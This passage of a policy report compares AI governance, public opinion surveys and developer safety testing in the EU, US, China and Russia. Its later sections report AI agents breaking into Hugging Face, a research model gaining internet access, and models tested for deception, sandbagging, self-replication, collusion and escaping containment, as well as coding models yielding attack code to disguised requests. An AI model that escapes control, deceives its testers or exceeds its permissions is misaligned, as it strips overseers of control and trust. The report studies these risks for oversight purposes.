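Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as infrastructure that the state must keep stable. They call this difference "structural incommensurability" and argue that goodwill and technical adjustments alone cannot reconcile the three sets of rules, because they do not regulate the same object.

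### Do the three really govern different things?

The American result rests on very little text. In the US texts, "robustness" and "reliability" each appear in 15 windows, the number that a single occurrence of a word produces. Each word therefore occurs only once, a few words away from "safety", and both may come from the same list in the same sentence. "Harm" occurs 72 times and also appears near "safety" more often than chance would predict, although its score is only 0.18. It is better evidence of how American officials use "safety", and it does not suggest that they see safety mainly as an engineering problem. The European result is much firmer, because "health" occurs 83 times and shares most of its windows with "safety".

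The three scores are also not comparable. By Guo and Zhang's counts, *anquan* appears in about 37% of the Chinese windows and "safety" in about 14% of the American ones. When a word is that common, its neighbours cannot score highly. "Stability" shares 128 of its 135 windows with *anquan*, but it would have scored only about 0.26 even if it had shared all of them. The Chinese term for rights and interests never occurs without *anquan* nearby, yet it scores 0.225, slightly less than "stability", because it is rarer. The figures therefore do not show that stability dominates the Chinese idea of safety, or that the link between "stability" and *anquan* is weaker than the American one between safety and robustness.

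Guo and Zhang call *anquan* a "super-node" that connects technical matters with political ones. But *anquan* is linked to 14 other terms, the same number as "safety" in the European and American networks. They also calculated betweenness, which measures how often a term lies on the shortest path between two others and is the usual test of whether it acts as a bridge. *Anquan* scores 0.051, almost the same as "safety" in the US texts. The highest scores in the Chinese network are for "research and development" (0.298) and "algorithm" (0.286).

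Part of the contrast arises because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which Guo and Zhang count as separate words in English. Some neighbours of *anquan* therefore come from discussions that an American official would call "security". For a like-for-like comparison, Guo and Zhang would have had to merge the two English words or separate the two senses of the Chinese one.

They also judged their predictions generously. They expected "safety" in the EU texts to be close to terms such as fundamental rights, the market and criteria. Health was the closest term by a wide margin, and fundamental rights scored only 0.199, but they still reported strong support for their hypothesis.

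Even with better numbers, finding different words near the same term would not prove that two governments regulate different things. Doctors and insurers use different words around "cancer", but they mean the same disease. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess their models for dangerous abilities, including helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks and evading their developer's control. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, point out that TC260 lists the same dangers in its Framework, so officials in California and China share at least these worries.

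A weaker version of the conclusion is better supported. Terms for generated content and labelling are central to the Chinese network, while the EU network centres on conformity assessment, the procedure for checking a product before sale. This fits what is known about the binding rules in both places. Guo and Zhang caution that policy texts set out an ideal and that officials may apply them differently.

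### A search for overlap

Siddiqui and colleagues compared documents by reading them rather than using software. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents from governments and companies, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They picked out 430 passages and sorted them by the risk or governance method discussed, using a scheme adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents. For each topic, they then judged whether the overlap between the two countries was strong, moderate or weak.

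They found strong or moderate overlap on several topics. Both sides worried about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems, wanted many kinds of organisation to take part in governance, and saw AI as a way to improve safety. These aims are fairly uncontroversial, which may make them suitable for diplomats looking for a first agenda item.

The American documents gave much more attention than the Chinese ones to testing for dangerous capabilities. Such tests check, for example, whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

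Chinese institutions have since published a good deal on the subject. In February 2025 a new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, TC260 issued a guide that sorts generative AI emergencies into four levels of severity. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI proposed a voluntary framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that no model should cross, including for biological threats and loss of control. Zhang and colleagues see Chinese policy converging with European and American state rules, but still recommend that Chinese regulators start requiring tests for catastrophic risks. The gap that Siddiqui and colleagues found has therefore narrowed much more in voluntary and advisory texts than in binding rules.

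The method Siddiqui and colleagues used has weaknesses. Researchers who code texts by hand often have two people classify the same passages separately and then calculate how often they agree. The study gives no such figure, so a reader cannot tell whether another team would have rated the same overlaps as strong. It also covers more than twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, which gave a topic more chances to appear on the Chinese side. And an overlap shows only that both sides raise a subject, though they may mean different things by it. An official who asks for transparent algorithms, for example, may want companies to explain decisions to customers or to file details with the regulator, and a Chinese company may have to do both.

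### Why one study finds division and the other agreement

The two teams asked different questions, and each team's method suits its question. Guo and Zhang wanted to explain why countries that talk about AI in similar ways regulate it differently, and NPMI ranks words that appear disproportionately often near "safety" above words that are common everywhere. Siddiqui and colleagues were looking for subjects that the two governments could discuss, so they counted a topic if both governments raised it.

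The level of detail matters as much. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, coded 74 national strategies by hand under both broad and specific headings. Ethical use of AI appears in 68 of them and support for research in 71, but human rights appear as a goal in only 23 and national security in 15. They call this pattern "divergence-within-convergence", in which governments adopt the same general language but differ over what to do. A researcher could therefore find either consensus or disagreement in the same documents, depending on whether they looked only at the broad headings or only at the specific ones.

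*AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) compares lists of risks and reports seven categories that appear in European, American and Chinese rules alike. It also reports a category for disrupting social order that appears only in the Chinese rules.

In a doctoral dissertation, *No Fate But What We Make*, Schoch (2026) used software to compare 37 official documents from 2016 to 2024 by both wording and meaning. He found that the United States, the EU and China used distinctive vocabularies but increasingly shared the ideas behind them, particularly on AI safety, ethical principles and the need for standards. He concludes that coordination may be easier than the wording suggests, which is almost the reverse of what Guo and Zhang infer. His result does not settle the dispute, because software that scores two passages as similar in meaning can miss an important legal difference between them, but it shows that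 computer analysis does not always lead to Guo and Zhang's conclusion.

### How much depends on the choice of documents

Guo and Zhang name only three of their documents: the EU's AI Act, which is binding law; Biden's Executive Order 14110, which was an instruction to federal agencies; and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which is a diplomatic proposal. Lawyers drafting a statute have to repeat defined terms such as "conformity assessment", but diplomats don't. Some of the difference between the networks may therefore come from the kinds of document compared. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) has the same problem, since it compares European law with Chinese regulatory guidance and Executive Order 14110.

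Trump cancelled that order in January 2025, after Siddiqui and colleagues had collected their texts but before they published. Guo and Zhang used it a year after the cancellation. The most frequent term in their American texts is "automated system", which occurs 209 times. The phrase is typical of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the Biden White House published in 2022, so documents in that style probably influence the results heavily. Both studies are better evidence of what the Biden administration wrote than of current American policy.

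Ramich, Potemkina and Demina (2026), in *Competition of regulatory paradigms in the field of AI*, show how much a document's language can depend on its year. They counted "safety" 25 times in the 2022 Blueprint, 12 times in a 2023 framework from the US standards institute and once in Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025. Some of that fall reflects a real change of policy, but the rest may be due to the kinds of document, since the Blueprint lists citizens' rights and the Action Plan is about winning a race.

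Their comparison with China is weaker. They chose keywords separately for each country, and "innovation" is the only one they counted for both. They counted "safety" only for the United States, and "national security", "control" and "social stability" only for China, so the counts almost inevitably make China look more concerned with control. They describe social stability as one of the concepts around which China builds its discourse, but they found the phrase only three times in five documents, which they read in English.

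In *How countries write their AI futures*, Antoine and Chalmers grouped 56 national strategies by theme. The United States, represented by its 2025 Action Plan, fell into a growth-oriented group with Britain, Brazil and Bangladesh. They note that the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put it in a different group, so a country's placement can depend on a single document. China's strategy was grouped with those of India and Japan, though neither country would be described as following a Chinese model.

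Russia is missing from nearly all of this work. Neither Guo and Zhang nor Siddiqui and colleagues used any Russian texts. Ramich and colleagues, who work at a university in Moscow, did not use any either. Faveri and Bhasin list Russia among the countries with a strategy but report totals for all countries together. A researcher could start with the 2019 strategy, its 2024 amendments and the 13 articles of the new AI law. But these texts have so few pages that a single sentence could determine the result of a count, as one may have done for "robustness" in the American texts.

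## Opinion surveys in the three countries

Surveys are the main way to learn what people outside government, science and industry think of AI. Chinese respondents have been far more positive about it than American ones since at least 2022. Russian views are harder to compare, because the main international surveys of 2026 left Russia out and Russian pollsters ask different questions. Most polls cover jobs, privacy and everyday products, and rarely cover the catastrophic dangers that scientists and officials discuss.

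### The Ipsos AI Monitor

The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,532 adults online in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April 2026, according to Malay Mail (2026). The survey covered China and the United States but not Russia. Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with statements about products and services that use AI.

| Statement | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| They have more benefits than drawbacks | 85% | 38% |
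| They make me excited | 83% | 33% |
| They make me nervous | 40% | 64% |

The Chinese figures for excitement and nervousness add up to 123%, so at least 23% of Chinese respondents felt both.

Ipsos cautions that its samples in several countries are more urban, educated or affluent than the population, and describe the more "connected" part of it. The Chinese sample is one of these, because an online panel there misses many older and rural people. This probably inflates the Chinese figures but cannot explain the whole gap with the United States. If the panel represented only 70% of Chinese adults, and nobody in the other 30% thought AI had more benefits than drawbacks, the national figure would be about 60%, still well above the American 38%.

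Chinese respondents' enthusiasm about AI probably doesn't come just from a habit of agreeing with whatever statement an interviewer puts to them. That habit is more common in some countries than in others, but it would also have led Chinese respondents to agree that AI makes them nervous, and they agreed with that much less often than Americans did.

Another company's survey, the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, found a gap of similar size. In China 72% of people trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States, according to ANR-Lab, a research group at HSE University in Moscow.

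### American opinion in 2026

Americans are using AI more, but their opinion of it has not improved. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February. About half used chatbots, far more than in 2024. Four in ten expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and far fewer expected a positive one. About two-thirds thought AI was advancing too quickly, and only 2% thought it was advancing too slowly.

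It is hard to tell how many of these people had catastrophe in mind. When Pew asked which technology they first associated with AI, about three in ten mentioned chatbots and about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction. Roughly seven in ten expected AI to make their personal information less secure. These answers fit Julian Gewirtz's impression that the public cares most about everyday harms, but they do not confirm it, because Pew did not ask the same people about biological weapons or loss of control.

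Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, reports that 39% of Americans think AI does more harm than good. The figure was 40% in 2023 and 31% in 2025. The survey also found that 79% expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years. In a February poll by YouGov (2026) for the Economist, 58% of respondents had little or no trust in AI.

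The choice of answers offered also strongly affects the results of these polls. Only 9% of Americans told Gallup that AI does more good than harm, while 38% told Ipsos that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. Gallup offered the answer that AI does equal amounts of good and harm, which 52% chose. Ipsos also asked specifically about products and services, which people may like even if they dislike AI's effects on society. Comparing Gallup's 9% with Ipsos's 85% for China would therefore greatly exaggerate the difference between the two countries.

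Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports on a separate survey of 3,488 adults in June. When asked which country was more advanced in developing AI, 36% chose China, 12% chose the United States, 18% considered them about equal, and 33% were not sure. The public is largely wrong about this, since American companies build the most capable models. But Pew did not ask for reasons, so respondents may have been thinking of robots, factories or the number of engineers.

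Americans in the same survey were divided on how important it is for the United States to lead the world in AI. 43% said it was extremely or very important, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% against 34%). The difference by age was larger, with 56% of people aged 65 and over giving that answer, compared with 26% of those under 30. Older Americans and Republicans evidently find the race narrative more persuasive.

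### Chinese students on cooperation and extinction

Foreign writers often use a small 2024 survey to learn what Chinese people think about catastrophe. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at China's two leading universities, 510 at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, from 18 to 20 April that year. They recruited participants through online forums open only to current students and paid each a small sum. Many of these students will have influential careers, but they do not represent Chinese people in general, as Corvino and Li stress.

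About 80% of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate it. Corvino and Li also asked whether "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". About 61% disagreed and 26% agreed. Most of those who disagreed presumably thought cooperation was necessary, but a student who expected AI to be unsafe whatever the two countries did would also have disagreed.

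When the students ranked possible causes of human extinction, misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. American adults ranked AI similarly low in a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, so the result does not show indifference particular to China. Existential risk also came second, after surveillance, when the Chinese students chose the AI risk that concerned them most. They seem to have considered extinction a serious risk of AI, but AI a less likely cause of extinction than nuclear war.

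The two countries differed more on whether to slow down. Of the students, 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, and 43% opposed it. In American polls from 2023, between 51% and 61% supported one. In a Chinese survey by Zeng Yi's research centre, about 27% wanted to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 6% wanted to pause research on all large models.

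Chinese respondents may hide opinions that could get them into trouble. The students answered anonymously but had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid. Corvino and Li point out that the questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States were political, and that the majority answers matched the government's position. But the students' top concern was surveillance, an unlikely choice if they were mainly afraid of the authorities, though some may have meant surveillance by companies. Questions about whether AI products are exciting carry much less political risk, so self-censorship probably distorts the Ipsos results less.

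The survey's age is a bigger problem. The students answered more than two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before Xi Jinping called for measures to prevent loss of control, so their answers are poor evidence of what Chinese students think now.

### Russian polls

In Russia, HSE University, a state institution, and the research company ROMIR surveyed 2,500 people aged 18 to 65 in 2024. All were fairly advanced users of information technology from ROMIR's online panel. *Information Technologies as Perceived by Russians* reports the results. The survey asked quite directly about runaway AI, with two questions on the same scenarios: "how far do these events worry you?" and "how do you rate the probability of these scenarios?"

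| Scenario | Worried | Think it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Companies or countries use the technology maliciously | 41.2% | 48.2% |
| AI gets past its software limits and escapes its creators' control | 34.4% | 38.5% |
| AI takes over decisions on using lethal weapons | 35.9% | 37.8% |
| AI, robots or technology in general threaten humanity's existence | 32.8% | 37.3% |

The summary slide gives 32.6% for the last scenario instead of 37.3%, apparently because someone copied the figure for a robot uprising from the next line of the chart. The researchers described the uprising as intelligent machines tired of being humanity's "slaves", wording that probably reminds people more of films than of real AI systems.

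In every row, more people thought the event was possible than worried about it. They worried more about data theft than about any of these scenarios, and 57% feared that fraudsters would use leaked data against them. On many questions, up to 40% gave no clear assessment.

Pollsters in all three countries have asked about a threat to humanity, but in ways that are hard to compare. About 17% of the Chinese students agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 64% disagreed. In a 2023 YouGov poll of American adults that Corvino and Li used as their model, 44% thought AI was very likely (17%) or somewhat likely (27%) to cause human extinction. The Russian figure was 37%. These results don't show that Americans are the most frightened, because the Chinese sample consisted of elite students and the Russians were asked about robots and technology in general. Rethink Priorities also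 got lower American figures when it asked about extinction within the next 10 or 50 years.

HSE and ROMIR repeated their study a year later, and 81% of the respondents had also taken part in the first wave. ROMIR's *Practice vs. Panic* reports that the share who used AI rose from 27.3% to 39.2%, and that 61.5% saw benefits in the technology. ROMIR's president, Andrey Milekhin, concluded that "practice wins over myths". But the share who were not worried about technology entering daily life rose much less, from 39.5% to 42.6%.

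VTsIOM, the state-owned pollster, asked Russians a question that Pew had asked Americans, which allows a rare direct comparison. According to bizon.ru, 49% of Russians and 60% of Americans would feel uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI to diagnose illness and recommend treatment, while 40% and 39%, respectively, would be comfortable. On this subject at least, Russians seem closer to Americans than to the enthusiastic Chinese respondents in the Ipsos survey. VTsIOM interviews about 1,600 people by phone for its regular polls or uses an online panel recruited by phone, so its samples should be broader than ROMIR's. In its digest for May and June 2026, VTsIOM warns that question wording can bias results and reports that about a quarter of Russian internet users turn to AI when looking for work, mostly to write CVs and cover letters.

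The state-controlled bank VTB paid for a survey in February 2026. About 25% of respondents feared that their employer would replace them with AI in the next five to ten years, and 7% had come across such a case. www1.ru's *A Quarter of Russians Fear Losing Their Jobs Due to AI* (2026) attributes the fear to Russians in general, but VTB surveyed only 1,500 adults in towns of more than 100,000 people. The result also can't be compared with Gallup's 79%, because VTB asked people about their own jobs and Gallup asked about jobs across the country.

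All these Russian figures come from state-owned organisations or from a company working with a state university. None comes from the Levada Center, the independent pollster whose results many foreign researchers prefer. The source matters less for a question about chatbots than for one about the war or the president, but Russians may still hesitate to criticise a technology that Vladimir Putin promotes.

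### Public support for military AI

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey about AI in war. In January 2026, Ipsos interviewed 1,000 people for the study in each of nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States. Ipsos did not interview people in Russia, but it asked respondents how much they trusted Russia to behave responsibly.

People rated six uses of AI on a scale from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three did not directly involve lethal force:

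- analysing satellite images to identify enemy supply routes;
- recommending safe evacuation routes during combat;
- controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications.

The other three did:

- identifying potential targets for future air strikes;
- suggesting options for attack during combat;
- detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention.

Respondents in every country were more favourable to the non-lethal uses, and liked the last item least. Britain's average for that item was 3.89, the only one below the scale's midpoint of 4. The question described a defence system, and an autonomous weapon sent out to attack would probably have been less popular.

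Support was generally higher in China and Taiwan than in Europe, and people there distinguished less between lethal and non-lethal uses. Jungherr and colleagues checked whether people in different countries used the scale in the same way, and found that they could compare national averages for the lethal and the non-lethal uses separately, but not for all six uses together. Only about 5% of the variation in answers was between countries, so nationality is a poor guide to what any one person thinks.

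The best predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI benefits society. Each extra point on the scale measuring this belief went with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for each point on a scale of hawkishness. Jungherr and colleagues were surprised to find that people who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive. They suggest that some people may want their own army to have a dangerous technology because they expect other armies to get it. Fear of AI evidently does not always make people want less of it, and this could apply to civilian AI as well.

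### Why are Chinese respondents more positive?

The gap between Chinese and American opinion of AI predates ChatGPT by at least ten months. Corvino and Li cite an Ipsos report from January 2022 in which 78% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI. Neither recent accidents nor the warnings of Sam Altman and Dario Amodei can have created the gap.

Censorship and propaganda may add to the enthusiasm for AI in China, where the media can't freely criticise a national priority, but they cannot explain the whole pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics, shows that people in several Southeast Asian countries with different political systems and media are also very positive. In 2025 Indonesia was level with China at the top for excitement. In 2026, 70% of Malaysians told Ipsos that AI products excited them,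 compared with 38% of western Europeans.

Another explanation is trust in government, since people may welcome a technology more readily if they expect the authorities to deal with its dangers. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54%. Trust was highest in Singapore (81%) and Indonesia (76%), so countries with more trust are often more optimistic about AI.

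Trust is difficult to test as a cause, however. In China, people may be cautious when answering questions about trust in the government. In the United States, the answers partly reflect who is president. Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose by 20 points between 2024 and 2026, to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. People outside China also see its government quite differently. In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), more people trusted their own country and the EU to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China. The median share expressing trust across the 25 countries was 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China, according to Stanford HAI.

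There is more evidence for the economic explanation. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 78% of Chinese respondents expected AI to save them time, compared with 56% worldwide, and they were unusually hopeful about its effect on jobs. Only 33% of Americans thought AI would improve their own job. A University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries also found that over 80% of employees in China regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. That survey was also online, but the differences between countries remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education.

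Opinions about AI can differ widely even among people who live under the same government. In a 2024 Pew survey, 73% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of American adults. That 50-point gap is about as large as the one between China and the United States in the Ipsos survey. The experts have more to gain from AI than the public does, but they also know more about it, so self-interest may not be the only reason for the gap.

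Economic expectations may partly reflect how people already feel about AI, since someone who likes AI will also tend to expect good things from it. Using AI doesn't reliably make people like it, either. Young Americans use chatbots more than older Americans do, yet 47% of those under 30 told Gallup that AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. The share of them who expect AI to reduce jobs has risen from 62% to 75% over the past year. Using AI probably makes people more positive about it when they expect to profit from it, and less positive when they think it will take the job they hoped to get.

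The most likely explanation is that economic hopes account for much of the gap and trust in government for some of it. National averages can't properly separate the two, because many of the most hopeful countries are also among the most trusting.

### Does public opinion influence policy?

American voters have so far had little visible effect on federal AI policy. Stanford HAI reports that 41% of Americans thought federal regulation would not go far enough and 27% thought it would go too far, yet Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. Politicians may respond later, particularly on jobs and children.

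Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections, though they watch public opinion. TC260 lengthened its list of AI dangers despite the public's enthusiasm, so the 85% in the Ipsos survey is weak evidence of how seriously Chinese officials take AI risk. In Russia, a quarter of the city dwellers in VTB's survey feared losing their jobs to AI, but Putin welcomes the prospect of AI replacing workers.

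## How developers test and restrict their models

Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes time, and a company can lose customers by delaying or weakening the model. Decisions about testing and restricting models are therefore a useful check on what executives and officials say about AI risk. American developers publish far more about these decisions than Chinese developers do, but in the second half of 2026 two Chinese companies restricted new models and publicly gave safety as the reason.

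### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Most consist of if-then commitments: if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must put certain protections in place before going ahead with it. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, after developing it with METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached one of the framework's danger thresholds, so it made the model harder to jailbreak and guarded its parameters more closely.

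At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. According to Zhang and colleagues, eight have not done so, including all three Chinese signatories: Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published policies, none from a Chinese or Russian developer.

Chinese companies have signed joint pledges instead. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, promised through a state-backed industry alliance to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. A revised text in July 2025 also covered the abuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. A pledge about AI agents received 13 signatures in February 2026. These pledges are quite general and do not specify which test results would lead a company to hold back a model. Few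 companies publish their results. Concordia AI found risk evaluation results from only three of 13 Chinese developers, and DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking without releasing the findings.

The published frameworks also have serious gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated developers on how well they define the amount of risk they will accept, and all scored below 25%. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure severity. For loss of control, most describe research that developers hope to do rather than safeguards they have. Even a precise threshold can be undemanding. Future of Life Institute (2025), an American non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risk, recorded in its comparison of company policies that xAI's 2025 limit for loss of control was a dishonesty rate below one in two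 on a test called MASK.

Companies can also rewrite their own policies. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that one company can't solve the problem by stopping. In July the institute's reviewers concluded that companies were weakening their pledges while their models improved, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

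American developers now have less freedom to drop their frameworks altogether. Under California's frontier AI law, a large developer must follow the framework it publishes or face fines of up to $1 million. It must also report an incident within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California carries out its law to influence AI governance well beyond the state. In China, compulsory security assessments deal mainly with content, and no rule requires developers to publish thresholds for catastrophic risks.

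### Conditions for release at American companies

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the most detailed recent account of how a frontier developer decides whether to release a model. According to the paper, the company divides a model's life into research, use by its own staff and public release, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. It also writes safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use.

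During research, OpenAI assumes that it cannot rely on the model to behave well. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out so that engineers can find weaknesses in the containment. Once staff or customers use a model, the company relies more on the model to behave well and on software that monitors it.

Under these rules, OpenAI has already held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's own advisers and a committee of its foundation's board review such decisions. But OpenAI created much of this system after the break-in at Hugging Face in July, so the system is better evidence of how the company responds to an accident than of how it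 acts on a warning.

Anthropic's record is harder to interpret. Two months after abandoning its promise to pause, the company withheld Mythos from the public, which showed more caution than its written policy alone would have suggested.

Outsiders have some access to the American companies' internal systems. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot study of the risk that AI agents working inside a company would act against its wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

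### The Shanghai framework and its tests

China's most detailed equivalent of an American safety framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 as a model for developers to adopt. Some of its ideas appeared earlier in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which argues that safety should advance at the same rate as capability, like a line at 45 degrees on a graph of the two. That paper builds on American frameworks, presenting its early-warning thresholds as an extension of policies such as Anthropic's.

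The framework's red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, such as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", and its yellow lines give early warning of them. To place the lines, assessors consider where someone will use the model, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible. The lines create three zones:

- in the green zone, a developer can release the model normally and keep monitoring it;
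- in the yellow zone, it needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release;
- in the red zone, it should suspend development, release or both.

The laboratory then applied the method to 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Eight came from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the rest from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) reports that none crossed a red line.

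| Risk area | What the tests looked for | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Breaking into servers; turning a software flaw into a working attack | All green |
| Biological and chemical | Correcting laboratory procedures; dangerous knowledge; refusals | Could not rule out yellow for most |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models | Most yellow |
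| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Secretly pursuing a different goal during AI development | All green |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone given |

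Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, had worse safety scores for self-replication and deception. Newer models also had somewhat lower scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

The biological result resembles what Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier, when testers also could not exclude a serious danger. Anthropic was testing its own product and strengthened the safeguards. The Shanghai laboratory was mostly testing other companies' products, and nothing obliged Alibaba or DeepSeek to act on the yellow-zone results.

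The laboratory used some foreign tools, including Inspect, a testing program from the British AI institute. Foreign researchers can therefore repeat some of the work, which is a considerable advantage over a certificate from an agency that keeps its methods private. However, the laboratory also develops its own models and, awkwardly, included none of them among the 18.

The cyberattack result was soon out of date. In late 2025 the laboratory and two partner institutions still found that none of seven frontier models could get past real defences such as a web firewall. By August 2026 Z.ai was advertising a model that had found thousands of security flaws in widely used software. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adds ways to reduce the risks it measures, and the project's website, AI45Lab, recommends retesting models periodically.

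### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI set up a monitoring platform in 2025 to follow such changes. It began with models from 15 developers around the world and covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. Each model gets a capability score and a safety score, both based on tests. The safety tests check, for example, whether the model refuses harmful requests. A risk index combines the two scores, so a model that becomes better at hacking gets a higher index unless its safeguards improve enough to compensate.

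The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found record risk in all four areas. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports increases over the previous year of 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. These figures track the highest risk index that any model had reached so far, so the typical model may have changed much less.

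National origin explained only part of the differences. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk. Risk from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models rose early and then fell in three of the four areas. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply for xAI's Grok, as did biological risk for Tencent's Hunyuan. The Beijing organisation that produced these scores ranks two American companies as the safest, so it is probably not adjusting its scores to please the Chinese industry.

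Many models had weak safeguards, wherever they came from. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20% of the time. Meanwhile, four models did better than human experts at finding mistakes in biology laboratory procedures.

Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter of the year, but safety against loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that refusing dangerous requests is fairly simple to train and test, while loss of control is much harder to measure. In its first report, Concordia AI relied on MASK, the honesty test that xAI also uses, reasoning that a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Only four models scored above 80 out of 100. Dishonesty is a sensible warning sign, but a model could be truthful in conversation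 and still exceed its permissions when working as an agent.

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference on 19 July, and then announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The increase was far larger than in 2025. Some of it may come from the new version, since harder tests or a different scale can change an index even when the models stay the same. Some increase is still believable, because hacking abilities improved a great deal in 2026.

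### CAICT's tests of coding models

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, has a more official role than Concordia AI. In July 2025 it tested 15 open-weight coding models (nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek). It rated two of the 15 as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable".

The detailed results are more worrying than the ratings. Concordia AI reports that people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of their attempts, and that 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers disguised their requests with more advanced techniques, the models refused fewer than 40% of them. The models resisted requests to rewrite malicious code a little over half the time. CAICT tested no American models in this round, so the figures cannot show whether Chinese coding models are more dangerous than American ones.

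CAICT publishes most results without naming the model, so readers can learn little about particular products. For example, ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* mentions a Chinese reasoning model whose rate of harmful output rose by 200% under attack, but CAICT does not identify it. Companies volunteer for the tests and can earn a certificate, and they might be less willing to take part if CAICT published their failures. However, customers who want to avoid the two high-risk coding models cannot tell from the published results which ones they are.

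The tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the dangers in its expanded benchmark, according to Concordia AI. CAICT's first results of the year were for agents that run on personal devices. The agents seldom produced harmful content but often failed to refuse unsafe tasks.

### Restrictions by Z.ai, Moonshot and ByteDance

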